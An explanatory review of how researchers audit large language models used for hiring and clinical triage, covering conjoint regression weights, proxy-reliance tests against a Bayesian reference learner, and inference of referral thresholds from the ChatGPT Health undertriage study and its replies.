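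Hoffman warned that even a formula that predicts every judgment doesn't reveal how the judge thinks, because different formulas can give identical answers. For positive numbers, X + Y always equals √(X² + Y² + 2XY), so no set of judgments could show which one a person was using. Likewise, regression weights summarize how an LLM's scores change with the prompt but don't describe the calculation inside the model.

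### Résumé experiments in economics

To learn what employers respond to, economists began sending them fictitious résumés. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés that had randomly assigned names. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The study also found an interaction between name and résumé quality, in which a better résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30% for white names but by less for Black names.

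Callbacks are an imperfect measure of preference, because an employer may ignore an excellent applicant who seems likely to turn the job down. *Incentivized Resume Rating* (Kessler, Low and Sullivan, 2019) therefore asked employers separately how interested they were in a candidate and how likely the candidate was to accept. The 72 employers each rated 40 résumés they knew were fictitious. In return, each got the résumés of ten real students who matched their ratings, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. One extra grade point, such as a 4.0 average instead of a 3.0, raised interest by about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale. A prestigious internship raised it by 0.9, and a summer job as a barista or cashier had no clear effect.

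These researchers varied many attributes at once but drew the combinations at random, because no person will rate thousands of résumés. An LLM can rate that many, so a researcher can test every combination.

### Gemini's weights for freelance developers

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) estimated these weights for Malt, the European freelance marketplace where they work. They created 10,800 profiles of full-stack developers and 16 project briefs, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score all 172,800 pairings three times. The attribute values they list would give 21,600 profiles, so the design may not have covered every combination. Malt was using this model at the time, though newer Gemini models have since come out.

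Hoffmann and colleagues asked for the probability of hiring on a scale of 0 to 10. Their regression compared each profile with an ideal one: a European man with a master's degree, the right skills, enough experience, a strong reputation on the platform and a daily rate that matched the client's €400. The table gives the largest effect they found for each attribute.

| Attribute | Largest effect on the score |
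|---|---|
| Experience (1 year instead of 5) | −2.25 |
| Reputation on the platform (none) | −1.19 |
| Skills (a distant match) | −0.69 |
| Daily rate | −0.52 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.50 |
| Part-time or full-time preference | −0.09 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Size of former employer | −0.05 |
| Industry of former employer | −0.04 |
| Female name | +0.002 |
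| Arabic name | +0.001 |

Names and part-time preference had no statistically significant effect. Most of the weight falls on attributes that a client would plausibly care about, which is reassuring. The price penalty is odder, because Gemini marked freelancers down for charging less than the client offered as well as for charging more. One of its explanations was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", but the profile already stated how much experience the freelancer had.

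A model may give little weight to information it has recognized. *What Counts as Evidence?*, a 2026 study of 13 LLMs, tested separately whether a model could identify a cue when asked and whether the cue affected its judgment. It found that models that recognized the same evidence could rely on it very differently.

#### Different weights for different groups

To test whether Gemini judged groups by different standards, Hoffmann and colleagues added interactions between each attribute and the freelancer's gender, ethnicity or education. For an Arabic name, they found:

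- a penalty of 0.026 points when everything else was ideal
- a penalty for too little experience that was 0.071 points smaller than for a European man
- a penalty for having no reputation that was 0.068 points larger

A newcomer to the platform with an Arabic name therefore scored about 0.09 points lower than an otherwise identical European man, while an inexperienced developer with an Arabic name scored about 0.05 points higher. Such differences nearly cancelled out in the average, so the overall effect was only +0.001. Gemini judged women more strictly on low rates and industry background but more leniently on lack of experience and a bachelor's degree.

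Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. That conclusion is too strong for effects this small. The largest of the three effects for Arabic names is about a twentieth of the standard deviation of the scores (1.3 points). With 172,800 pairings, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The differences would matter mainly when a client chooses between nearly identical freelancers.

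The average for women also isn't near zero for every job. When the researchers repeated the experiment with writers of search-engine content, Gemini gave women significantly lower scores on average.

### What randomization does and doesn't establish

Because the researchers set the attributes independently, a difference in average scores must come from the attribute they changed, not from something that usually accompanies it. This establishes that the attribute affects the score for this model, prompt and set of profiles, but the weights could differ with others.

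The range of values tested affects how the attributes rank. Experience came first partly because the researchers compared one year with five. If they had compared four years with five, the penalty would probably have been much smaller, and skills might have ranked higher. Going from five years to nine added only 0.07 points, so experience doesn't have a single weight.

The wording of the question matters too. A freelancer who wants to work from home is less likely to accept an on-site job, so the 0.50-point penalty might reflect Gemini's estimate of whether they would take the job rather than how well they would do it. Kessler and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking employers two questions, which would also work for an LLM.

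#### Unnatural combinations

Testing every combination produces some strange profiles, such as a freelancer with nine years' experience who charges €300 a day and another with one year's experience who charges €500. A model might treat such profiles as suspicious and score them in ways that rarely matter in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues accept this drawback in order to separate the attributes. Their approach conflicts with Brunswik's argument that experiments should use a representative sample of real situations. Kaufmann and colleagues say many later studies of judgment have neglected this principle.

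Rare combinations also affect the averages. The standard measure in this field is the average marginal component effect, which Jens Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes, averaged over the mix of the other attributes. The effect can therefore change with the mix. In the worked example, experience adds an average of 2 points when half of the freelancers have the required skill. If 90% have it, as might happen on a specialized platform, experience adds an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points.

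Researchers can check for this by reweighting their results to match real applicants. Kessler and colleagues did so for grades, and their main findings held up.

#### What a high R² means

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which had no interactions, reached an R² of 0.90. A more flexible statistical model that allows interactions reached 0.93, and the researchers take the small gain as evidence that Gemini's scoring is largely additive. That is a fair description of the scores overall, but the formula's typical error is still about 0.4 points per pairing (√0.10 × 1.3), more than the 0.3 points Gemini took off for having a closely related skill instead of the required one. Random variation can't explain much of the error, because Gemini gave the same score all three times for more than 97% of pairings. The rest must come from interactions or from details the formula leaves out.

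The employers in Kessler and colleagues' study were much less predictable. The basic regression had an R² of 0.13, and adding differences between employers and some further résumé details raised it to 0.48. People are also inconsistent. *Man vs Model of Man* lists boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction among the reasons someone judges the same case differently on another day.

A screener can be consistent and still judge applicants badly. For example, one that gave every man a 9 and every woman a 3 would have an R² of 1.

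### Which weights would be right

An evaluator needs a standard to judge whether a weight is too large or too small. Recruiters' weights, a written analysis of the job and measured performance are all possible standards, and they can lead to different judgments. For example, Gemini deducted 1.19 points from newcomers to Malt. Clients may well also prefer freelancers with a track record on the platform, but a track record isn't among the criteria in the sample brief, and it might or might not predict good work.

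#### Recruiters' weights

For *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 1,725 people with hiring experience in the UK and the US chose between pairs of fictitious CVs. An LLM could judge the same pairs, and its choices could be compared with the participants' choices. Hoffmann and colleagues propose a similar comparison using their own profiles but haven't yet reported one.

A screener that agreed with recruiters would be a good substitute for them, but it would also share their faults. In Kessler and colleagues' study, employers hiring for science and engineering jobs rated white women and minority men about half a point below equally qualified white men. Employers' indifference to paid summer jobs also disadvantages students who can't afford an unpaid internship. The recruiters' ratings that Zhang and colleagues studied hardly predicted job performance.

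#### A written job analysis

A job analysis sets out what the work requires before anyone sees the applicants, so it doesn't depend on recruiters' habits. Roy and colleagues used the required and preferred qualifications in each job description as a simple version. They reasoned that a résumé with all the required qualifications should at least make the shortlist. This approach identifies which inputs should count and in which direction, but not how much each should count.

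Even so, it can reveal possible mistakes. Malt's sample brief lists Node.js, a programming tool, under required skills and says five years' experience is "preferred". But Gemini deducted over three times as much for having one year's experience as for knowing a quite different tool instead of Node.js. That looks backwards, although one year is far short of five, and the developers with the wrong tool still had the other required skill, JavaScript.

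#### Measured performance

The lens model compares the weight a judge gives each cue with how well the cue predicts the outcome. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* describes doing this for doctors whenever the patient's true condition can be established independently. Dawes, in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, calls a linear model "proper" if its weights best predict the outcome. Such weights are a natural statistical standard for an LLM.

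This is the only one of the three standards that tests whether an input is informative, but the selective labels problem limits it. Malt would have the fewest client reviews for newcomers, so it would struggle to determine whether their 1.19-point penalty is justified.

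## Comparing a model's reliance with what the evidence supports

Suppose a triage model moves a patient down the queue when someone changes only the neighborhood in her record. The model may be relying on a false link between neighborhood and health, or on a real one. An invariance test would count the change as an error, while a sensitivity test could count it as a success. To decide which result is right, an evaluator needs to know how strongly neighborhood predicts health.

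*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test with this problem. The test adds one detail at a time to children's emergency cases and checks whether ten open-source models change the ESI level. The ESI handbook tells nurses to disregard some of these details, such as how the child arrived and how crowded the department is, so changing the level because of them is a mistake. Earlier emergency visits are harder to classify because they might reflect a chronic illness or only the lack of a family doctor.

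Economists face the same ambiguity when an employer treats two groups differently. The employer may dislike one group, or may hold accurate or inaccurate beliefs about how the groups differ. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 7% of empirical papers on discrimination in economics consider inaccurate beliefs, and that leaving them out leads researchers to misidentify the cause.

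Wu and Xiao measure both how much a model relies on a field and how much reliance the field's predictive value would justify. Regression weights describe only the first.

### A simulated population with a hidden group

Wu and Xiao generated their patients by computer, so they knew exactly what every field predicted. In the main version, each patient has twelve numeric fields. Eight are task fields, which always contribute to the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies, whose values tend to be higher in one of two groups. The model never sees the group, and the group doesn't directly affect risk. The researchers can set the proxies' own contribution to risk, β, to zero or to a positive amount.

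The test then works as follows:

1. A program draws 99 pairs of patients, a third of them with nearly equal risk. The patient with the higher true risk is the target.
2. The program makes two altered versions of each pair. In one, the target's proxies have the values she would have as a member of group 1, and in the other, the values she would have in group 0. Her task fields and the other patient stay the same.
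3. The prompt lists eighty other patients with their risk scores, then the pair, and the model chooses whom to treat first.
4. The model judges each version twice, with the target listed first and then second, so that a preference for one position cancels out.

The replacement preserves how far the target is from their group's average. For example, if membership of group 1 adds 0.8 to a proxy and a patient is 0.3 below her group's average, the proxy is 0.5 in the version where she belongs to group 1 and −0.3 in the version where she doesn't.

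Wu and Xiao tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-max and GPT-5.6 Terra (Sonnet, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT below). Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models.

### The proxy-specific effect

The measure of reliance is the proxy-specific effect (PSE):

PSE = (1/n) × Σ [(Z₁₁ + Z₁₂)/2 − (Z₀₁ + Z₀₂)/2]

Z is 1 if the model picks the target and 0 if it picks the other patient. The first subscript is the group whose proxy values the target has, the second is her position in the prompt, and n is the number of pairs. Here is the calculation for five invented pairs:

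| Pair | Group 1 values, listed first | Group 1 values, listed second | Group 0 values, listed first | Group 0 values, listed second | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The contributions add up to 1, so the PSE is 1/5, or 20 percentage points. On average, the model is 20 points more likely to choose the target when she has group 1's proxy values. In pair D the model picks whoever comes first, so that pair contributes nothing. Pairs B and E cancel each other out, so a PSE can be near zero even when the proxies changed some choices.

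### The true rule and the reference learner

Wu and Xiao compare each model's PSE with two references, which they calculate from the same pairs and the same replacements.

The true rule picks the patient with the higher true risk. When β is zero, the proxies don't affect risk, so the rule's PSE is exactly zero.

The reference learner is a Bayesian linear regression that estimates the fields' weights from the same eighty examples the model sees. It begins by assuming that each weight is probably between −2 and 2, with zero the most likely value, and then adjusts to the data. Its estimates are

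ŵ = (XᵀX + 0.25 × I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the examples' fields, and y contains their risk scores. I is the identity matrix, and 0.25 is the variance of the noise in the scores divided by the variance of the initial assumption. With eighty examples and a single standardized field, the formula divides by about 80.25 where ordinary regression would divide by 80, so the initial assumption hardly affects the result.

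The learner is needed because a useless field can look useful by chance in eighty noisy examples, and a model that relies on that field has still reasoned correctly from the examples it was given. With eighteen fields, for instance, the learner's own PSE was −5 points when the true value was zero.

A model shows excess reliance if the 95% confidence interval for its PSE minus the reference lies entirely above zero, and a shortfall if the interval lies entirely below zero. If the interval includes zero, there is no clear difference. This is only weak evidence that the model's reliance matches the reference, because with 99 pairs the intervals are often about 15 points wide.

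### Reliance barely changes as the proxies become useful

When the proxies predicted nothing, the reference learner's PSE was zero, while the four models' PSEs were between 21 and 29 points. The prompt didn't specify whether high values were good or bad. In another version with no examples, the models' PSEs were similar, at 20 to 23 points, but that prompt specified that higher values meant greater severity, so the models may only have been following instructions.

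Wu and Xiao then raised β in three steps, until the proxies accounted for about a third of the variation in true risk. The table gives the PSE in percentage points.

| | β = 0 | β = 0.30 | β = 0.45 | β = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0 | 6 | 17 | 27 |
| Reference learner | 0 | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Sonnet | 21 | 21 | 26 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 24 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| Qwen | 25 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT | 29 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

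DeepSeek's PSE was 24 points when the learner's was 0, so all 24 points were excess. When the learner's PSE was 23 points, DeepSeek's was 21, which is about what the examples support. An audit that recorded only how much the decisions changed would give nearly the same result in both cases.

To summarize how well a model adjusts, Wu and Xiao fit a line:

PSE of model = α + γ × PSE of learner

The tracking slope γ is 1 if the model adjusts as much as the learner and 0 if it doesn't adjust at all. It averaged 0.05 across Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen, with bounds of −0.04 and 0.13. If the evidence justified 20 more points of reliance, these models would add about 1. The researchers later measured GPT twice more at each level, and its slope was 0.28, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.53.

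A model could produce this pattern by ignoring the risk scores and adding up all twelve numbers. Its slope would be exactly zero, because the patients it ranks are the same at every level, and it would also rely on useless proxies. Every task field raises risk in this simulation, so adding everything up is a reasonable guess. Wu and Xiao didn't test this explanation, and it can't fully explain the pattern, because the models did learn something from the examples. With six fields, the examples cut Sonnet's error rate from 37% to 21%.

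### Ordered and arbitrary labels

If models treat any larger number as a sign of greater need, their reliance on a useless proxy should fall when its values no longer look like a scale. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each useless proxy into four equal-sized bins. One version of the prompt labeled the bins "level 1" to "level 4", and the other used two-letter codes in no particular order. The patients, the examples and the information in the bins were the same in both versions.

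| Model | PSE, ordered labels | PSE, arbitrary labels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

All four models relied more on the ordered labels than on the arbitrary ones, although DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. GPT's difference is also uncertain. It is the average of two runs, and in the first, GPT relied slightly more on the arbitrary labels (4.6 points against 4.0).

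Order doesn't explain all of the excess. Qwen still showed 10 points of reliance on the arbitrary codes. For Sonnet, GPT and DeepSeek, replacing exact numbers with four ordered levels had already cut reliance by more than half. The levels keep the order but discard the detail within each bin, so part of the original effect may depend on how large the numbers looked.

An evaluator can run the same check on a real screener or triage model by replacing a value such as "deprivation level 4" with a code. This works only for fields whose order is in doubt. Replacing pain levels 2 and 9 with codes would remove information the model needs, so it might ignore the difference between them.

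### What the fields are called

Wu and Xiao also renamed the proxies without changing the numbers. They replaced names that sounded like laboratory measurements, such as "oxidative stress ratio", with names that described neighborhoods and jobs, such as "neighborhood care access". In prompts without examples, the new names reduced reliance on the useless proxies by 21 points for Sonnet, 15 for GPT, 9 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek. The models may be cautious about social information, but some of the new names, such as "community health index", also make high values sound good, even though the prompt said they were bad.

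Adding the eighty examples should have brought reliance close to zero under either set of names. Instead, Sonnet's reliance on the fields with social names rose from −1 to 19 points. It was still 16 points when the researchers adjusted the examples so that no proxy correlated with the risk scores.

In a further test, each proxy had a correlation of 0.4 with the scores, but almost none of it remained after controlling for the task fields. With the laboratory-style names, Sonnet's reliance rose by 12 points and the learner's by only 2. Sonnet seems to have relied on the simple correlation without adjusting for the task fields.

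*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs can learn to override a misleading name. The researchers gave five models small prediction problems based on physical formulas, such as how far a beam bends given its width and depth. They scored a prediction +1 if it followed the roles the names implied and −1 if it followed the opposite roles. The median score was 0.89 when the examples fit either interpretation, and −0.24 when five examples contradicted the names. As the number of contradicting examples rose to twenty, the names' influence fell towards zero. In four of the five models, this was consistent with Bayesian updating.

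The difference may come from the number of fields. Ma and colleagues used two inputs and an exact formula in these problems, while Wu and Xiao used twelve fields and noisy scores. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with eight standard statistical methods on tables of varying width. Opus was the only one that became less accurate as the number of columns grew. It could still find and copy an answer hidden in one of up to 60 columns, so it could read wide tables but had trouble combining their columns.

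GPT's results fit this explanation. When the number of fields rose from six to twelve, the share of pairs it misranked rose from 9% to 33%, and its reliance on useless proxies rose from 7 to 29 points. Some of the excess reliance therefore probably comes from a general weakness at learning from tables of numbers. *Robustness is Important* (2025) describes a related weakness. In some settings, renaming or reordering a table's columns changed the size of LLMs' prediction errors by as much as 82%.

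### Why accuracy can't stand in for reliance

Two models can make about the same number of errors but differ greatly in how much they rely on a proxy. When the useless proxies had social names and the prompt contained no examples, Sonnet misranked 31% of pairs and DeepSeek 30%. Sonnet's reliance on the proxies was −1 point, and DeepSeek's was 16 points.

A single model can also have similar error rates but different reliance when its examples change. With six fields, two different sets of examples gave Sonnet error rates of 27% and 26%, but its reliance was +10 points with one set and −8 with the other.

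Accuracy can also improve without any change in the model's behavior. Qwen's accuracy rose by 15 points as the proxies went from useless to highly predictive. Wu and Xiao took the choices Qwen had made when the proxies were useless and scored them against the new true ranking. The accuracy of those choices rose by 12 points because Qwen had already been relying on the proxies.

When the prompt contained eighty examples, going from six fields to eighteen raised Sonnet's error rate, but the effect on reliance depended on how much the task fields overlapped:

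| Task fields | Number of fields | Error rate | PSE of useless proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly distinct | 6 | 21% | 16 |
| Mostly distinct | 18 | 39% | 23 |
| Overlapping | 6 | 17% | 12 |
| Overlapping | 18 | 27% | −2 |

Accuracy and reliance are somewhat related. Sonnet's choice was more likely to depend on the proxies when it ranked a pair wrongly. Across conditions, the correlation between reliance and the amount by which Sonnet's error exceeded the learner's was 0.26, after adjusting for the number of fields. The interval runs from −0.12 to 0.56, so a moderate relationship is possible. But even with a correlation of 0.56, an employer or hospital could not work out a model's reliance from its error rate.

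### A test on hospital records

Wu and Xiao also ran the test on Sonnet using records of real patients with diabetes whom US hospitals discharged between 1999 and 2008. Sonnet chose which of two patients should get a follow-up call first. The true rule used nine fields, such as the number of medications and the length of stay, with weights fitted to actual readmissions. This rule predicts readmission only weakly (AUC 0.598).

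The patient's insurer and source of admission served as proxies for race and had no weight in the rule. Sonnet never saw the patient's race. The data covered Black and white patients. For each target, the researchers replaced both proxies with values that a patient of the other race with a similar record might have had.

Over 1,200 pairs, the average effect was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. The reference learner's effect was 1.3 points, so there was no clear excess or shortfall in the model's reliance.

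This near-zero average is weak evidence of how Sonnet uses insurance. The replacement left both proxies unchanged for 821 of the 1,200 targets and moved only 42 into or out of the category for patients who pay for themselves or have Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Even if each of those 42 changes had raised the target's chance of selection by 40 points, the average would have risen by only 1.4 points.

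Wu and Xiao therefore ran a positive control, a test in which the model should respond. They changed every target's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid and gave Medicaid a positive weight in the true rule. Under that rule, the change should have raised the target's chance of selection by 10.4 points. With Sonnet, it rose by 40.3 points, almost four times as much.

The researchers suggest that the near-zero average fits their results on labels, because insurers have no natural order for a model to misread. The positive control makes this explanation less convincing, because "Medicaid" and "Blue Cross" are unordered too, and Sonnet responded to them very strongly. A model could have learned from its training data to associate Medicaid with greater need, even without numbered levels.

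Both results could matter to a hospital. The average suggests that Sonnet's use of these two fields would barely change how often it called patients of one racial group first, but the control suggests that a patient's insurer could easily determine whether she gets the first call.

### Whether the reference is fair to the models

The useless proxies in the main test had names such as "inflammation composite". A doctor would expect inflammation to matter, and it predicted nothing only because Wu and Xiao had set its weight to zero. The reference learner had no such assumption built in, so the comparison arguably penalizes the models for their medical knowledge.

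However, eighty examples should overcome even a fairly confident expectation. Suppose a learner started out believing that a field's weight was 0.4, give or take 0.2, and the examples pointed to zero. If the fields are standardized and unrelated to each other, its new estimate would be

(25 × 0.4) / (25 + 320) ≈ 0.03

The 25 is the precision of the initial belief (1/0.2²), and the 320 is the precision of the examples (80/0.25). So medical knowledge would justify very little reliance after the model had seen the examples.

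The learner also has an advantage that is harder to dismiss. Wu and Xiao gave it the correct form of the rule, a weighted sum, and the correct amount of noise, while the LLMs had to infer both from eighty rows of numbers. A learner that also considered curves and interactions would need more examples, and its reliance on the proxies might rise more slowly as they became useful. A slope somewhat below 1 might therefore be reasonable for an LLM, but a slope of 0.05 would be hard to defend.

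Giving the models time to reason might also help. In the main test, Qwen's reasoning was turned off and Sonnet had to answer immediately. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, had six models combine a few example numbers with a statement about the average of the population the numbers came from. Without reasoning, every model they could test that way made far too little use of a precise statement. With reasoning, four of the six came close to the Bayesian answer. But that task has one quantity to estimate instead of twelve weights, and GPT showed excess reliance in Wu and Xiao's test even though it did reason.

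#### Variation between runs

GPT's reliance on useless proxies was 29 points in August 2026, and 20 and 23 points in two runs in October. All three are far above zero, but the gap between the highest and lowest is larger than many of the differences between models. The confidence intervals don't include this variation, because they are calculated with the recorded answers held fixed.

DeepSeek's reliance of 24 points is also less robust than it looks, because its choices often depended on which patient came first. Among pairs where the order made no difference, its reliance was 3 points. Wu and Xiao argue that these pairs are unrepresentative, since the proxies can affect a choice most when a model is undecided. This is plausible, but it means that much of DeepSeek's reliance comes from choices that were already unstable.

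#### No human comparison

Wu and Xiao didn't test people, so we don't know whether nurses would make the same mistakes. A nurse who sees "level 4" next to an unfamiliar field might also assume that it is worse than "level 1". If so, hospitals should change how they display such fields to nurses as well as models. If nurses learned from the eighty examples and the models didn't, the problem would be with the models rather than the display.

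### Predictive value and fairness

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, recommend that tests of LLMs separate factual questions from questions of values and law, because the two kinds call for different interpretations and remedies. Wu and Xiao's method addresses only the factual question of how much a neighborhood predicts about readmission, not whether a hospital should use it to decide whom to call.

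In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) classify the inputs to a hiring decision by legal status instead of predictive value. They generated about 60,900 résumés that follow US population statistics and had eight models score them. They then estimated how much of the score gap between men and women, or between racial groups, came through education and experience, and how much came through names and addresses. They treat the first part as potentially lawful, because an employer might show that it reflects a business necessity, and the second part as unlawful. In 6 of their 120 evaluations, opposing effects nearly canceled out, so a comparison of average scores would have shown no gap.

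The two methods can reach opposite conclusions about the same screener. If an applicant's address predicts job performance and the screener gives it exactly the weight the data support, Wu and Xiao's method finds no excess, but Yu and colleagues would still flag the address. If the screener gives years of experience five times the weight the data support, and men have more experience, Yu and colleagues would classify the resulting gap as potentially lawful, but a comparison with a reference learner would show that the screener gives experience too much weight.

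Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs could be divided differently, and that whether a given pathway is fair is a normative question. An employer or hospital therefore has to decide which fields a model may use before it can interpret either kind of result. The model should not rely at all on a field that has been ruled out, however well that field predicts the outcome, and an invariance test is enough to check this. If a field is allowed, the employer or hospital needs outcome data to estimate how much reliance is justified.

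## Separating medical judgment from the cost assigned to errors

A triage model can give every input the right weight and still make a bad decision. Suppose two models are given the same note and both estimate a 30% chance that the patient needs emergency care. One sends her to the emergency department, but the other tells her to see a doctor tomorrow because it requires a higher probability before sending anyone to the hospital. If she turns out to be seriously ill, the second model's error doesn't show that it missed a relevant input, and more medical knowledge might not have prevented it.

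### The referral threshold

How much certainty a model should need depends on how costly each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that the patient needs emergency care. An unnecessary visit has a cost of 1, a missed emergency has a cost of R, and correct decisions cost nothing. Sending the patient then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and not sending her has an expected cost of R × p. Sending her is cheaper if

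R × p > 1 − p

which rearranges to

p > 1/(1 + R)

| Cost of a missed emergency (R) | Threshold | Patient with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 | Not sent |
| 5 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | Sent |
| 10 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 | Sent |

Medical evidence can help estimate p, but choosing R is a value judgment. Two hospitals could agree about every patient's risk and still choose different thresholds, for instance because one has a much more crowded emergency department.

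### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days of its launch, and their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), is the source of the 51.6% undertriage rate that Cai and colleagues cite.

Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians decided whether each patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the 60 versions, they accepted either of two neighboring options.

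The researchers ran each vignette in 16 versions, covering every combination of four details:

- the patient is Black, or the prompt doesn't mention race (which stood for a white patient)
- the patient is a man or a woman
- the patient does or doesn't repeat someone else's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious"
- the patient does or doesn't mention an obstacle to getting care, such as transportation

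Of the 960 responses, only 64 concerned patients for whom the emergency department was the sole correct answer. ChatGPT Health told 33 of these patients to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. The 64 responses cover just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood:

| Condition | Undertriaged, symptoms and history only | Undertriaged, with findings added |
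|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

ChatGPT Health often mentioned the danger in its explanations and then played it down. One explanation described the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but added that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. In some ketoacidosis cases, the model identified the condition but called it early or mild. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours, it chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. These patterns are consistent with a high threshold for sending patients to the emergency department, although a written explanation is weak evidence of what caused a decision.

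#### Effects of the added details

Other people's opinions had the clearest effect. Among the vignettes with two acceptable levels, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with these opinions and 3.3% without them. The opinions made the odds of a shift about 4.5 times as high in the raw counts, and 11.7 times as high in a statistical model that allowed for differences between vignettes (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6).

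This effect was less dangerous than it sounds. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care, perhaps because some of the opinions were false alarms rather than false reassurance. Of the 32 shifts that occurred with an opinion in the prompt, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. These remarks also don't explain the missed emergencies, because among patients who clearly needed urgent or emergency care, undertriage was lower with an opinion (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), though the difference could be due to chance.

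Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one. ChatGPT Health undertriaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients who clearly needed urgent or emergency care. The data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less undertriage for Black patients to 14 points more.

Adding laboratory results produced the most striking failure of invariance. A 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a banner for a suicide crisis line in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results, even though normal blood tests don't make a suicidal patient safe. In another scenario, however, the banner appeared more often with test results than without them.

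### Replies to the study

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because health conversations don't usually unfold this way.

A referee in the study's peer review file objected that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and that the 16 versions of each case mostly gave the same result, so the researchers hadn't really tested the model 960 times. Ramaswamy and colleagues had also tested textbook cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these would lower its undertriage rate from 52% (33 of 64) to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

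In the longest published reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models the 60 vignettes without the added details. On the four emergency vignettes, undertriage was 17% with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice, undertriage was 50% when the models answered in free text and 21% when they answered with a single letter. The researchers have withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that natural conversation rescues triage performance.

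They also question whether the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues' three physicians thought so, citing treatment guidelines, but the physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed. Without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health's undertriage rate would be 5 of 32, or 16%.

Newer models still underestimate the urgency of some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on respiratory questions in which ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

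### Inferring the cost of a missed emergency

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reused the vignettes to find out whether such errors come from poor medical judgment or from a high threshold. They tested six models, including GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health ran on at the time of the original study. Their method works as follows:

1. One prompt asks for the probability that the patient needs emergency care now. It doesn't mention costs.
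2. A separate conversation presents the same patient and asks whether to go to the emergency department now, yes or no.
3. A regression finds the probability at which the model switches from no to yes. This is its threshold, t.
4. The researchers convert the threshold into a cost ratio, R = (1 − t)/t.
5. They repeat the yes-or-no question with a cost ratio in the prompt, and check whether the threshold moves to 1/(1 + R).

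For example, a model that switches at 0.2 behaves as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Real decisions don't switch perfectly cleanly, so the regression assumes that

log(probability of yes / probability of no) = M × p − U × (1 − p)

where M and U are the costs of a missed emergency and an unnecessary visit. The two answers are equally likely when p = U/(U + M), which is the same threshold as before, with R = M/U. Only this ratio has a meaning. Doubling both costs makes the switch sharper but leaves it at the same probability.

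### Ranking patients and choosing a threshold

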